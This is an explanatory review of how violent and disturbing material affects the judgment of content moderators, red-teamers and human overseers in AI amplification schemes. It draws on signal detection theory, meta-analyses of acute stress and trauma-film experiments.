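# How distressing and destabilizing content affects human judgment, and what protects reviewers

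## Disturbing material, review work and how errors of judgment are measured

Some jobs require people to look at violent, abusive or deeply unsettling material and make a judgment about each piece. Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Police analysts grade images of child abuse, asylum officers assess accounts of torture, and testers at AI companies rate the worst output they can get from a chatbot. Psychologists have good evidence that such work can harm the people who do it, but far fewer studies have measured whether it also harms their decisions.

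Suppose a moderator opens a video of a killing. She has to rate its severity and decide whether it stays up. Fifty more items are waiting: spam, insults, a street fight, a still from a horror film, another killing. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators often have to decide within roughly 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift, so she has little time to recover between items.

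A reviewer who is shown a video of a killing may look away and rate it on its first two seconds. She may still be thinking about it during the next ten items and mistake a threat for a joke. A street fight may seem mild by comparison, so that she approves a video she would have removed that morning. Or everything may look menacing, and she may even remove a still from a horror film. She may get every answer right but take three times as long. She may recognise a second killing from its thumbnail and skip it. Her answers may also be unaffected, but she sleeps badly that night.

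Red-teamers, who test AI systems by deliberately trying to make them produce harmful output, do similar work to moderators, but they have to elicit the material before judging it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a routine in which the tester gets a model to produce something disturbing, writes down the output and how harmful it could be, and then starts again.

### How one overseer's answer affects a whole system

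An overseer is a person who rates an AI system's behaviour, or answers questions about it, so that developers can train or check the system. When developers train on many thousands of ratings, a single wrong rating does little damage. Some proposals for supervising more capable systems depend much more on individual answers.

These proposals are called scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance. One family of methods relies on amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and passing those to a model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this as Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to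 a model M. Developers then train M to imitate Amp(M), and repeat. The training step is called distillation because it condenses the answers of a slow arrangement of people and models into one fast model.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure in detail. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help answer it, which the model then answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person gives a final answer. The developers record every decision the person makes, and a second model learns to imitate those decisions. The second model then takes the person's place and works with the first model to answer many more questions. The first model trains on the results. Early on, the first model's answers are random, so the person in effect works alone, but as the model improves, the person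 becomes a coordinator.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealized form of amplification. A person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build it, but theorists use it to think about what amplification would produce with unlimited computing power.

In a small, made-up example tree, the top question is about a conversation between a user and an AI system that is too long for one overseer to read.

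- Did the system help this user plan a killing?
  - Did the user mean to hurt a real person?
    - Does page 12 name someone who exists?
    - Is the torture scene on page 40 fiction, or a plan?
  - Did the system give practical help?
    - Could a reader follow the steps on page 41?
    - Do the steps go beyond what any library book contains?

Each of the four bottom questions can go to someone who sees a single page. Suppose that page 40 is really a plan, and that it sickens the overseer who opens it. She skims it and answers "fiction". The overseer above her combines "a real name" with "fiction" and concludes that the user meant no harm. The top answer is then "no", although three of the four people at the bottom did their work well. If the top answer needs all four to be right, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the top answer is right only about 81% of the time. Christiano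 and colleagues saw this loss in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each added level because a deeper answer requires several correct shallower ones.

Errors in an HCH tree are probably not independent, because every person in the tree is the same person, and a page that makes one copy skim would make the others skim too. The model that imitates the overseer also learns from the recorded decisions, including any lapses. On the five test tasks of Christiano and colleagues, amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions from the overseer, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Needing so few decisions is one of the method's attractions, but it also gives each decision more influence on the model.

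A wrong answer to a sub-question does not necessarily reach the final answer. An overseer can ask the same question in two ways and compare the replies, and in the 2018 experiments the overseer was also meant to return a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Checks like these should catch stray errors, but they are much weaker against an error that every copy makes for the same reason. The experiments do not settle this, because Christiano and colleagues used a hand-coded algorithm as the overseer, and disturbing material cannot upset an algorithm.

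### Names for what the material does to a person

Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or an upsetting event. Negative affect is unpleasant feeling, such as fear, disgust, anger or sadness, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how they feel. The two often occur together, but a sad film can lower a viewer's mood without causing much of a bodily stress response. For the moderator with fifty items left to review, both matter mainly in the minutes after the video.

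An intrusion is an unwanted memory or image of the material that comes to mind by itself. It could bring the killing back at item thirty. For *Intrusive memories to traumatic footage*, volunteers watched a distressing film, then lay in a brain scanner for six minutes and pressed a button whenever a moment of the film came to mind as a picture or a sound. For *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked content moderators to estimate how many work-related intrusions they had had in the past two weeks, from 0 to more than 100, and to rate how distressing these were from 1 to 7. Their definition included unwanted thoughts as well as images. The two counts therefore measure rather different things.

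Secondary traumatic stress and vicarious trauma are longer-lasting effects of exposure to other people's trauma. *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals*, a systematic review, describes secondary traumatic stress as an acute reaction that can follow a single exposure, with symptoms that often mirror clients' post-traumatic symptoms. Researchers often measure it with the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale, a 17-item self-report questionnaire on intrusion, avoidance and arousal. Vicarious trauma builds up over time and changes workers' beliefs, making them suspicious and cynical about other people and the world. *A Scoping Review of Vicarious Trauma Interventions for Service Providers* notes that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, along with "compassion fatigue", so the term a study uses doesn't reliably show what it measured. Both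 concepts grew out of work with clients, where harm comes through empathy with a person in the room. Moderators work with footage instead of clients, so the findings about therapists may not all apply to them.

A change in beliefs about the world could affect judgment a good deal. For example, someone who now expects the worst of strangers may read an ambiguous message as a threat. But this is a guess about behaviour, and a questionnaire on beliefs does not test it.

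Post-traumatic stress disorder, or PTSD, is a clinical diagnosis with stricter conditions. The Center for Substance Abuse Treatment's *Trauma-Informed Care in Behavioral Health Services* (2014) reprints the criteria from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The person must have had a qualifying exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence. They must also have at least one intrusion symptom, at least one form of avoidance, two or more negative changes in thinking and mood, and two or more changes in arousal. The symptoms must last longer than a month, cause significant distress or impairment, and not stem from a substance or another medical condition.

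Repeated or extreme exposure to the aversive details of traumatic events meets the manual's exposure condition for PTSD. The manual gives the example of a police officer who repeatedly encounters the details of child abuse. A note excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures, "unless this exposure is work related". Someone whose job is to review execution videos can therefore meet this clause, while someone who comes across one at home does not. Gauthier and colleagues apply the clause to content moderators for this reason. They also note that only a small minority of people who go through potentially traumatic events develop PTSD, about 4% in the work they cite, and that learning fear by watching others generally leads to lasting illness less often than direct physical danger does. Moderators can therefore be diagnosed with PTSD, but it is not the usual outcome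 of exposure, even though surveys of moderators find high rates of distress.

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) lists avoiding reminders of the content among the symptoms that moderators report. Most people with this symptom stay away from things like a street or a conversation, but a moderator's reminders are in the work queue, so avoiding them means not doing part of the job.

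### Four ways for answers to go wrong

A reviewer's work can suffer in four ways that call for different remedies. She may lose sensitivity, becoming less able to tell harmful items from harmless ones. Her threshold may shift, so that she still distinguishes the items as well as before but changes how bad one must be for her to call it harmful. She may slow down. Or she may avoid items by skipping or skimming them.

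Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the psychology of perception and memory, separates lost sensitivity from a shifted threshold. It treats each item as producing some inner impression of harmfulness. Harmful items produce stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, because some harmful posts look innocent and some harmless ones look dreadful. The reviewer says "harmful" whenever the impression passes her threshold. If the item really is harmful, that answer is a hit. If it is harmless, the answer is a false alarm. Two quantities follow from the two rates:

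d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about +1, and 16% gives about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that harmful and harmless items make; at zero the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The threshold measure, c, is zero when she leans neither way, positive when she leans towards "harmless" and negative when she leans towards "harmful". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, caution that some authors omit the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

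The figures below are invented. They describe one reviewer on a calm day and three ways a bad day could affect her.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Lost sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold shift towards "harmless" | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Threshold shift towards "harmful" | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |

In the second and third rows she misses the same share of harmful items, 31%, so a manager who looked only at misses couldn't tell lost sensitivity from a shifted threshold. If she has lost sensitivity, she needs rest, more time or a clearer view of the material. If her threshold has shifted, she can still tell harmful items from harmless ones, and examples that remind her where the line is might be enough.

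Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has changed. That finding has led to remedies that would not work if the cause were lost sensitivity. They also give an example from perception research that is closer to disturbing material, in which people seem to need a stronger stimulus to report a swear word than a neutral one. One Freudian-style interpretation was that the mind protects itself by perceiving unpleasant words less well. Another possibility is that people are more cautious about reporting swear words, because they do not expect them in a laboratory and find it more embarrassing to report one by mistake. Telling these explanations apart requires separate measures of sensitivity and threshold.

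The share of correct answers can be just as misleading as the share of misses. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 posts in a queue are harmful. On the calm day the reviewer judges 84% of the queue correctly and lets 8 harmful posts through. After the shift towards "harmless", her accuracy rises to about 92% because she wrongly flags far fewer innocent posts, but the number of harmful posts she lets through nearly doubles, to 15 or 16.

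Response times are the only measure of slowing, since d′ and c don't reflect how long a reviewer takes. A reviewer who starts taking a minute over each item may keep both figures unchanged but build up a backlog, or rush later if she has a quota to meet.

Avoidance is harder to detect because it can be mistaken for the other failures. Suppose the reviewer skips the 18 most gruesome of 100 harmful items, judges the rest as well as on the calm day, and the software files every skipped item as "harmless". She scores about 69 hits out of 100, with false alarms still at 16%. The formulas then give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.25, which suggest some lost sensitivity and some shift of threshold, although neither happened on any item she looked at. Skimming is even harder to detect, because a skimmed item still gets an ordinary answer and lowers d′ just as real confusion would. A log of how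 long she kept each item open might help distinguish skimming from confusion.

The formulas separate sensitivity from threshold cleanly only if impressions of harmful and harmless items both follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and it can be tested with graded ratings but not with plain yes-or-no answers. The measures also fail at rates of 0% and 100%, where z becomes infinite, and such rates are common in small samples. If five of the moderator's fifty items are harmful and she catches all five, her d′ has no usable value. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind, which turns five out of five into about 92%. This allows d′ to be calculated, but five items are still weak evidence about her judgment.

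### Why a symptom survey cannot show the error

Both formulas require items with known correct answers, including some harmless items. Symptom surveys contain no such items. Gauthier and colleagues measured moderators' PTSD symptoms with a 24-item questionnaire and counted a score of 27.5 or more as probable PTSD. They also used scales for depression, bodily symptoms, and alcohol and cannabis use, and trained evaluators conducted diagnostic interviews in one of their two samples. These methods carefully measure how moderators are doing, but not whether they judged posts correctly.

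Two moderators could both score 30 on that questionnaire while one has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 69% and 7%. A third moderator with no symptoms could have rates of 69% and 31% because he finds the platform's rules confusing.

Even a full diagnosis of PTSD would not establish that a reviewer's judgment is impaired. Poor concentration is one of six changes in arousal on the symptom list, and the diagnosis requires only two of them, so a person can qualify with a heightened startle response and poor sleep while concentrating normally. The criteria also require distress or impairment, so someone in severe distress can meet them while working flawlessly. Conversely, a reviewer whose threshold has drifted over a year of exposure may feel better than she did at the start, and a symptom survey would record that as an improvement.

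To find out which failure occurred, if any, researchers have to mix items with known answers into the queue, log review times and skipped items, and compare reviewers who have just seen disturbing material with similar reviewers who have not. If the known answers come from colleagues who have watched the same footage over the same year, researchers will miss any shift in threshold that the whole group shares.

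## Acute stress and negative emotion: effects on reasoning and decisions

Acute stress is one likely reason that someone who watches a disturbing video might give a wrong answer a few minutes later. Psychologists have measured its effects on memory, attention and choice in many experiments, but most of these didn't use disturbing material to cause the stress. One common method is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*, call the gold standard for psychological stress in the laboratory. A volunteer spends five minutes preparing a speech for a mock job interview, five minutes giving it, and five minutes repeatedly subtracting 13 aloud, starting from 1,022. Two experimenters in lab coats watch the speech and the arithmetic without reacting. In another method, the cold pressor test,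 the volunteer holds a hand in very cold water for up to three minutes.

### The stress response, step by step

The body responds to a threat in two waves. In the fast wave, the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to fight or flee, releases adrenaline and noradrenaline into the blood, and the heart speeds up. In the slower wave, a chain of signals from the brain causes the adrenal glands to release the hormone cortisol.

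Cortisol passes from the blood into the brain and binds to receptors in the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala. The prefrontal cortex supports working memory (the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information over seconds) and deliberate control of thought. The hippocampus supports memory for events, and the amygdala responds to new or emotional things. Adrenaline and noradrenaline in the blood cannot cross into the brain, but Mikneviciute and colleagues note that they can affect it indirectly through the vagus nerve.

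The usual explanation is that the chemistry of acute stress weakens prefrontal control, so attention goes to whatever is most striking. A moderator, for example, would keep focusing on the knife in a video and lose track of the rule about news footage.

The hormone response is the best-established part of this chain in humans, because researchers can measure it directly. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) put young pilots through a stern interview and mental arithmetic. The pilots' average heart rate rose from 79 to 98 beats a minute, and their salivary cortisol nearly doubled.

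It is less certain that stress hormones cause poor thinking. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, compared experiments on stress with experiments in which volunteers received a dose of cortisol. The dose impaired working memory at first but slightly improved it more than an hour later, whereas the impairment from stress grew with time. Studies with larger cortisol responses to stress did not show larger impairments. Weak doses cannot explain the difference, because even 10 mg, a small dose for such experiments, raises cortisol four or five times as much as a stressful event does. Shields and colleagues conclude that stress must act at least partly through something other than cortisol. They suggest cytokines, immune-system proteins that peak later than cortisol.

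The timing is also unsettled. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, report that stress harms working memory mainly in the first 10 minutes afterward and again after 25 minutes. If they are right, a moderator who has recovered 15 minutes after a distressing video may get worse again. Shields and colleagues found only that the impairment grew with time, but they modeled the effect of delay as a straight line, which could not have shown a recovery in the middle.

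Researchers disagree about the last step, in which attention goes to striking things. The most common theory is that stress diverts limited mental resources to the source of the stress, so the moderator would concentrate well on the killing but lose track of the policy. A newer theory is that stress shifts people from deliberate control to automatic reactions, which should also make her worse at ignoring distractions. Tests of inhibition, the ability to hold back a response or ignore irrelevant information, should help decide between the two theories, but their results are the most disputed part of the evidence.

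### How much stress impairs thinking

Shields and colleagues pooled 51 studies, with 2,486 participants, that each compared stressed people with a control condition on a test of working memory, inhibition or cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking). The table gives their results as Hedges' g, the difference between stressed and unstressed people in standard deviations. Negative values mean stressed people did worse. The examples from content moderation are illustrations that none of the studies tested.

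| Ability | What it might mean for a moderator | Effect of stress (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (34 studies) | Keeping a rule's exceptions in mind while watching | −0.20 (−0.33 to −0.06) |
| Cognitive flexibility (6 studies) | Switching from the rule on insults to the rule on violence | −0.30 (−0.58 to −0.02) |
| Inhibition, all tasks (22 studies) | | −0.08 (−0.24 to 0.09) |
| Response inhibition only | Not pressing "remove" out of habit | +0.30 (0.02 to 0.57) |
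| Cognitive inhibition only | Ignoring a gory picture when the question is about the caption | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.04) |

These effects are small. If scores follow bell curves, a g of −0.20 means a randomly chosen stressed person would outscore a randomly chosen unstressed one about 44% of the time, instead of 50%. Few managers would notice this difference in one reviewer on one day, but it could matter over thousands of decisions.

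The average effect combines very different results for easy and hard tasks. The effect was −0.30 when a task put a heavy load on working memory and −0.05 otherwise, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For studies that combined a heavy load with the strictest controls on factors such as medication, smoking and earlier tests, Shields and colleagues estimate an effect of −0.52. At that size, a stressed person would outperform an unstressed one only about 36% of the time. Stress might therefore harm moderators' judgment mainly on difficult items, such as a long threat full of code words, which probably demands more working memory than a spam post.

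More severe stressors also impaired working memory more. Impairments were larger in studies with a higher share of men too, but Shields and colleagues doubt that men are more vulnerable. The researchers who isolated the effects of stress most carefully often recruited only men, to avoid variation in sex hormones, and the apparent sex difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the controls.

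### The dispute over inhibition

Critics have objected to how the 2016 analysis sorted its tasks and to which studies it included. Roos and colleagues (2017) argued that it grouped together tests that measure different things. One of their examples was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Doing this well requires response inhibition to hold back the urge to read the word, but arguably also cognitive inhibition to ignore its meaning.

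In their reply, *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, Shields and Yonelinas removed the Stroop studies and repeated the analysis. The two kinds of inhibition still differed, but the benefit for response inhibition fell from 0.30 to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant, with only four studies left. Roos and colleagues had also singled out one study with the largest sample and the largest effect in that group. Without it, the benefit was 0.20 and still significant. The reply shows that no single choice created the result, but the estimate isn't firm, because removing a study or two shrinks it by about a third.

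Roos and colleagues raised another objection, which matters more for disturbing material. They wanted to include only studies that had confirmed a rise in cortisol. Shields and Yonelinas replied that some people are stressed without a rise in cortisol, including many women on hormonal contraceptives and people who were maltreated in childhood. They also found no significant difference between studies that had confirmed the stress biologically and studies that had not. This defence is reasonable, and it implies that a normal cortisol reading would not prove that a reviewer was unaffected. Shields and Yonelinas conceded that stressors of different lengths make the timing of effects hard to compare across studies.

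Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, challenged its findings on inhibition. Four of the studies used a test in which people press a key for most items and hold back for a few. Shields and colleagues classed these as cognitive inhibition, although they had classed two studies of nearly the same test as response inhibition. When Dang moved the four studies to response inhibition, the benefit of stress there nearly disappeared (g = 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.29). Other tasks in the cognitive group, such as repeating a list of numbers or pressing a key when a light appears, did not seem to measure inhibition at all. Removing them left only four studies, and Dang had doubts about two of those. He concluded that the effect of stress on both kinds of inhibition is undecided.

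That seems right, and it leaves open whether a stressed reviewer is more easily distracted. It does not affect the findings on working memory and cognitive flexibility, which Dang accepts.

In his recoding, stress had almost no effect on working memory in the five studies that asked people to repeat a list in its original order (g = −0.06). People seem able to store information under stress but have trouble working on it. Calderan, Gambarota and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Isolating Working Memory Gating Processes Under Stress*, which covered 42 studies with 2,008 participants. Stress reduced accuracy only in tasks that required people to both hold information and keep updating it, and it did not change their speed. A moderator under stress could probably still remember a username while reading one post, but she might have more trouble with a long argument in which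 she has to keep revising her understanding of who threatened whom.

Calderan and colleagues also ran their own experiment and analysed it with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until there is enough to answer. Stressed people gathered evidence more slowly but did not demand more or less of it before answering. In review work, that pattern would look more like lost sensitivity than haste.

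*Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies of social stressors, reports worse performance on tests of executive function but, in contrast to other findings, no effect on working memory tasks. Physical stressors such as cold water may explain part of the difference. The mix of tasks may also contribute, if many of them required little updating of working memory.

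### Older adults and pilots

Most of this research used young adults, and the impairment does not appear in everyone. Mikneviciute and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of healthy people with an average age of 60 or more, and could pool results from 12 of them. Stress did not impair working memory in this group. The estimated effect was slightly positive (0.16, interval −0.01 to 0.33), but "no impairment" is a safer reading than the enhancement they describe, because the interval includes zero. Stress did make memory for events somewhat worse (−0.26).

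Older brains may have fewer and less sensitive receptors for cortisol, which would weaken its effects. Older people also tend to be better at regulating their emotions. The studies did not test either explanation, but the second is more interesting for employers because people of any age might learn to regulate their emotions better.

Liang and colleagues tested 42 pilots with commercial licences, all men aged 21 to 25. The pilots are closer to professional reviewers in that they had trained for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Half took an adapted Trier test with questions from aviation exams, while a psychologist and a flight instructor, both in uniform, scored them and occasionally frowned. The others read aviation material and did easy sums. Everyone then watched a stream of digits and judged whether each one matched the first digit, the digit one place back, or the digit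 two places back.

Overall, the stressed pilots were as accurate and as fast as the others. In the one-back task they were slightly more accurate (95% against 92%). Their d′, a measure of sensitivity, was also higher (3.48 against 3.12), but not statistically significantly so.

The experiment can't establish that training protects people, because it included no untrained group. By the time the pilots did the memory task, their anxiety had fallen almost to its resting level, although their hearts were still beating faster. The sample was also far too small to detect a typical effect. Shields and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of about 0.2 takes 688 participants.

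The task may also have been too easy. Shields and colleagues counted this kind of test as a heavy load only when people had to look back three or more places, and they found hardly any effect of stress at lighter loads. The pilots' results fit that general pattern quite well.

### Stress and risky choices

A moderator who can't tell whether a threat is serious risks either overreacting to a harmless one or dismissing a real one. If stress made people reliably more cautious or more reckless, it might shift her threshold for "harmful" in a predictable direction.

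Gambling experiments have not consistently shown whether stress makes people take more risks or fewer. *Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) lists 16 earlier studies. In five of them stress had no significant effect, in five it increased risk-taking in at least some participants or conditions, and in three it made some participants more cautious. The other three found effects in both directions, depending on sex, the size of the risk or the time since the stress. In one of these, people were more cautious 5 and 18 minutes after the stress and took more risks at 28 minutes. Starcke and Brand proposed in a 2016 meta-analysis that timing, age and gender might explain such conflicts, but according to Parslow and Rose they found no statistically significant evidence for any of the three.

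Parslow and Rose suspected that mistakes were distorting the results of earlier studies of stress and risk. In many of these experiments, people choose between a safe and a risky gamble in each row of a list, and researchers count the safe choices. Suppose a volunteer prefers the safe option in 3 of 10 rows but picks the wrong option 20% of the time. She will average 3.8 safe choices (80% of 3 plus 20% of 7) and look more cautious than she is. A volunteer who prefers the safe option in 7 rows will average 6.2 and look less cautious than he is. If stress only made people careless, it could therefore appear to change their attitude to risk, in a direction that depends on their original preferences. Only 2 of the 16 earlier studies had considered this problem.

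Parslow and Rose ran a preregistered experiment with 194 participants. About 35 minutes after a group version of the Trier Social Stress Test began, participants chose between pairs of coin-toss gambles arranged in lists. The riskier gamble became steadily more attractive down each list, so anyone who switched to it and then back had probably made a mistake. This let Parslow and Rose separate errors from preferences. They found no overall change in attitudes to risk, and a Bayesian analysis gave substantial evidence that there was none. Women seemed slightly more cautious under stress, but that analysis was exploratory and the evidence for a sex difference was inconclusive. Because participants were tested at a single delay, the experiment cannot rule out a shift in the first few minutes.

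Acute stress also appears to have no effect on impatience. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies in which people chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as €20 now or €40 in a month. Several individual studies had found that stress makes people favour the immediate reward, but the combined data did not show this effect.

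van Herk, Schilder and colleagues are more pessimistic about decisions in general. In their 2024 review, *Heightened SAM- and HPA-axis activity during acute stress impairs decision-making*, they conclude that both hormone systems interfere with the processes that decisions require. The gambling results do not contradict them, because a preference for risk is not an error and can lead to the better choice. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* cites evidence that stress can stop people learning from feedback, but also that it can sharpen attention and speed up learning.

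Stress may affect reviewers more through habit than through appetite for risk. Porcelli and Delgado (2017), in *Stress and Decision Making*, describe early research in which stress biased decisions towards habit. In a queue of mostly harmless posts, the habitual answer is "harmless", so a stressed moderator who fell back on habit would be more likely to judge a post harmless, though no gambling experiment tests that prediction.

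### How emotion enters reasoning

Reviews of stress research mostly leave out unpleasant emotion that occurs without a full stress response. Mikneviciute and colleagues included only stressors known to raise cortisol, because a faster heartbeat may reflect only arousal. Much of this evidence therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who feels disgust for ten minutes with no change in cortisol.

The emotional content of an argument could also affect reasoning. An overseer reading a chat log might reason, "People who plan attacks study floor plans. This user is studying floor plans. So this user is planning an attack." The conclusion does not follow, since architects and burglars study floor plans too. Almost anyone would immediately see the same gap in the argument that a user looking up recipes must be planning a party because people who plan parties look up recipes.

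Fear might lead the overseer to accept the argument about the attack because its conclusion is too alarming to dismiss. It might also leave her less working memory to think of counterexamples. But the subject could equally make her more careful, because a mistake would matter or because she has dealt with such cases and knows what real planning looks like. The strength of her emotion alone would therefore not indicate whether it helped or harmed her logic.

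The stress experiments provide little evidence about reasoning on upsetting material, because most of their tasks use numbers, letters or shapes. Shields and colleagues tested whether stress affected inhibition differently when the task contained something emotional, such as angry faces, and found no significant difference. *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory* reports that social stress affected memory for emotional and neutral material somewhat differently. But recognising an angry face or remembering an upsetting word is very different from judging whether an argument about a killing is sound.

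### How laboratory stress compares with disturbing material

The Trier test stresses people by having others judge them in a situation they can't control. A moderator watching a video faces neither a judging panel nor the cold water used in the cold pressor test. Shields and colleagues rated stressors from 0 to 4, giving "watching stressful videos" a 0, the cold pressor test a 1, the Trier test a 3, and an hour as a mock prisoner of war a 4.

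Their analysis implies that each step up the scale worsens the effect on working memory by about 0.13. On that basis, the Trier test would impair working memory by about 0.39 more than a stressful video would. That difference is twice the average effect of stress across all the studies, so a single video might have little or no effect on working memory. *Exploring stress response's role in executive function impairments* provides a little evidence for this. In its experiment, a video of a school shooting did not predict how well young adults recalled strings of digits, although stress also seems to affect simple recall least.

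But the scale may underrate disturbing material. Shields and colleagues built it from features known to raise cortisol, mainly pain and social judgment, and their results suggest that cortisol does not explain the impairment. The scale doesn't measure horror, disgust or grief. It also describes a single event, whereas a moderator may see several killings in a shift. If her employer audits her decisions and disciplines her for mistakes, her job includes some of the social threat that makes the Trier test stressful.

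The laboratory also differs from moderation in the order of events. The speech or the cold water usually ends before an unrelated test begins, much as a moderator might close the video and move on to a spam post. While the video is playing, though, she has to judge the same thing that upsets her. If stress draws attention to its source, she might notice more about the killing and less about its context, including the caption that identifies it as news. An experiment on subtraction and digit strings cannot show whether she would then judge the video better or worse.

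## Thinking in the minutes after graphic footage

Some laboratories use disturbing footage, but most of them are studying memory. In the trauma film paradigm, healthy volunteers watch a distressing film and researchers record their reactions over the following days. The method dates from the 1960s, and *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity* (Gvozdanovic, Seifritz and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 70 studies since 2008.

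Their own experiment followed the usual procedure. Inside a brain scanner, 37 women watched a 14-minute film of a rape and beating, while 36 others watched neutral scenes with the same characters. All of them rated their mood, alertness and calmness before and after the film, then kept a diary of intrusions for seven days, noting how vivid and distressing each one was. Two psychologists read the diaries and decided which entries counted as intrusions.

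Most viewers of such films have at least one intrusion. *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Clark and Mackay, 2015) reports an average of five or six in the week after the film, across 16 studies with 458 participants. An intrusion is usually a single moment and rarely the whole story. According to Gvozdanovic and colleagues, the symptoms last for hours or days and decline within a week.

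That time course describes people who have watched one film. A moderator's week is closer to the exposure in research on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which Clark and Mackay also cite. People who watched six hours of coverage a day for a week reported more acute stress two to four weeks later than people directly exposed to the attack. Those who were already anxious may have watched more, so the coverage may not have caused all of the difference.

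Researchers use the paradigm mainly to study why only some moments of a trauma return as intrusive memories, so they count those memories and seldom test reasoning. In the experiment by Gvozdanovic and colleagues, the women lay still with their eyes closed for the first six minutes after the film, instructed to think of nothing specific, whereas a moderator would have been judging the next item by then.

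### Arithmetic and letter tasks after violent film

A few experiments use violent film to cause stress and then test thinking. Gärtner, Grimm and Bajbouj (2015), in *Frontal midline theta oscillations during mental arithmetic*, showed 31 men clips of extreme violence from the feature film *Irréversible*, with instructions meant to draw them into the scenes. For about ten minutes afterwards, the men worked through 50 addition problems, each showing two three-digit numbers and a proposed total, and had up to ten seconds per problem to say whether the total was right. Each man also did the task after neutral clips. There was a 20-minute break between the two sessions, and their order varied.

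The violent clips raised the men's cortisol and their ratings of unpleasant feeling. The men also answered sums more slowly after the violent clips (p = 0.033, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the clips had no effect). The number of errors did not differ significantly (p = 0.3). Across both sessions, the men took an average of 4.9 seconds per sum and got 11% wrong.

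The film may still have reduced their accuracy. The test statistics suggest slightly more errors after the violent clips, an effect about half as strong as the one on speed, and 31 men are too few to distinguish such an effect from none. The slowing is not certain either, because a result with p = 0.033 in a small sample may not replicate.

Roy, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modulating prefrontal cortex activity to alleviate stress-induced working memory deficits*, used violent clips from the same film in a study of 78 men. About 20 minutes after the clips began, the men started an n-back task, the kind of test the pilots took with digits. They watched for letters that matched the one two, three or four steps back. During the task, two thirds of the men received a weak electric current through the scalp, aimed at one of two areas in the front of the brain. The others received a sham current,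 so their results come closest to what would happen to an untreated reviewer.

Overall, the clips had no significant effect on hits (p = 0.28) or on d′, the measure of sensitivity (p = 0.14). The men in the sham group got fewer hits after the violent clips in the three-back task (p = 0.003), but not in the two-back or four-back task. Roy and colleagues suggest that two-back was too easy to reveal an effect and four-back too hard for anyone to do well. This is plausible and fits the wider finding that stress mainly impairs harder memory tasks. However, the test of whether the effect depended on both task difficulty and type of stimulation fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), so the result needs repeating.

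The sham group's d′ did not change significantly even in the three-back task. Roy and colleagues infer that the men also made fewer false alarms, which would offset the missed targets. If so, they had become less willing to say "match". But with only about 26 men in the group, a small loss of sensitivity could easily have gone unnoticed.

Cortisol again seems a poor explanation for the errors. In the sham group, men with more cortisol after the violent clips had higher d′ scores in the three-back task. The group that received stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the two stimulated areas, had more hits after the violent clips than the sham group. It also had a higher d′ across the violent and neutral sessions combined, so the stimulation may have improved performance in general rather than protecting specifically against stress.

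The pace of the two tasks may explain why one experiment found slower answers and the other found missed targets. The men checking sums usually needed only about half of their ten seconds, so they could take longer without making more mistakes. In the letter task, a new letter appeared every two seconds. Graphic footage may therefore slow people down when they control the pace and lead them to make more mistakes when they don't. Neither experiment tested this directly, but researchers could do so by varying the deadline, and the result would matter to moderators who have to meet a quota.

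This explanation is tentative, partly because Calderan and colleagues found that stress reduced accuracy on some memory tasks without changing speed. Most of the studies they pooled did not use violent film, and the difference might come from the type of stress, the tasks or chance.

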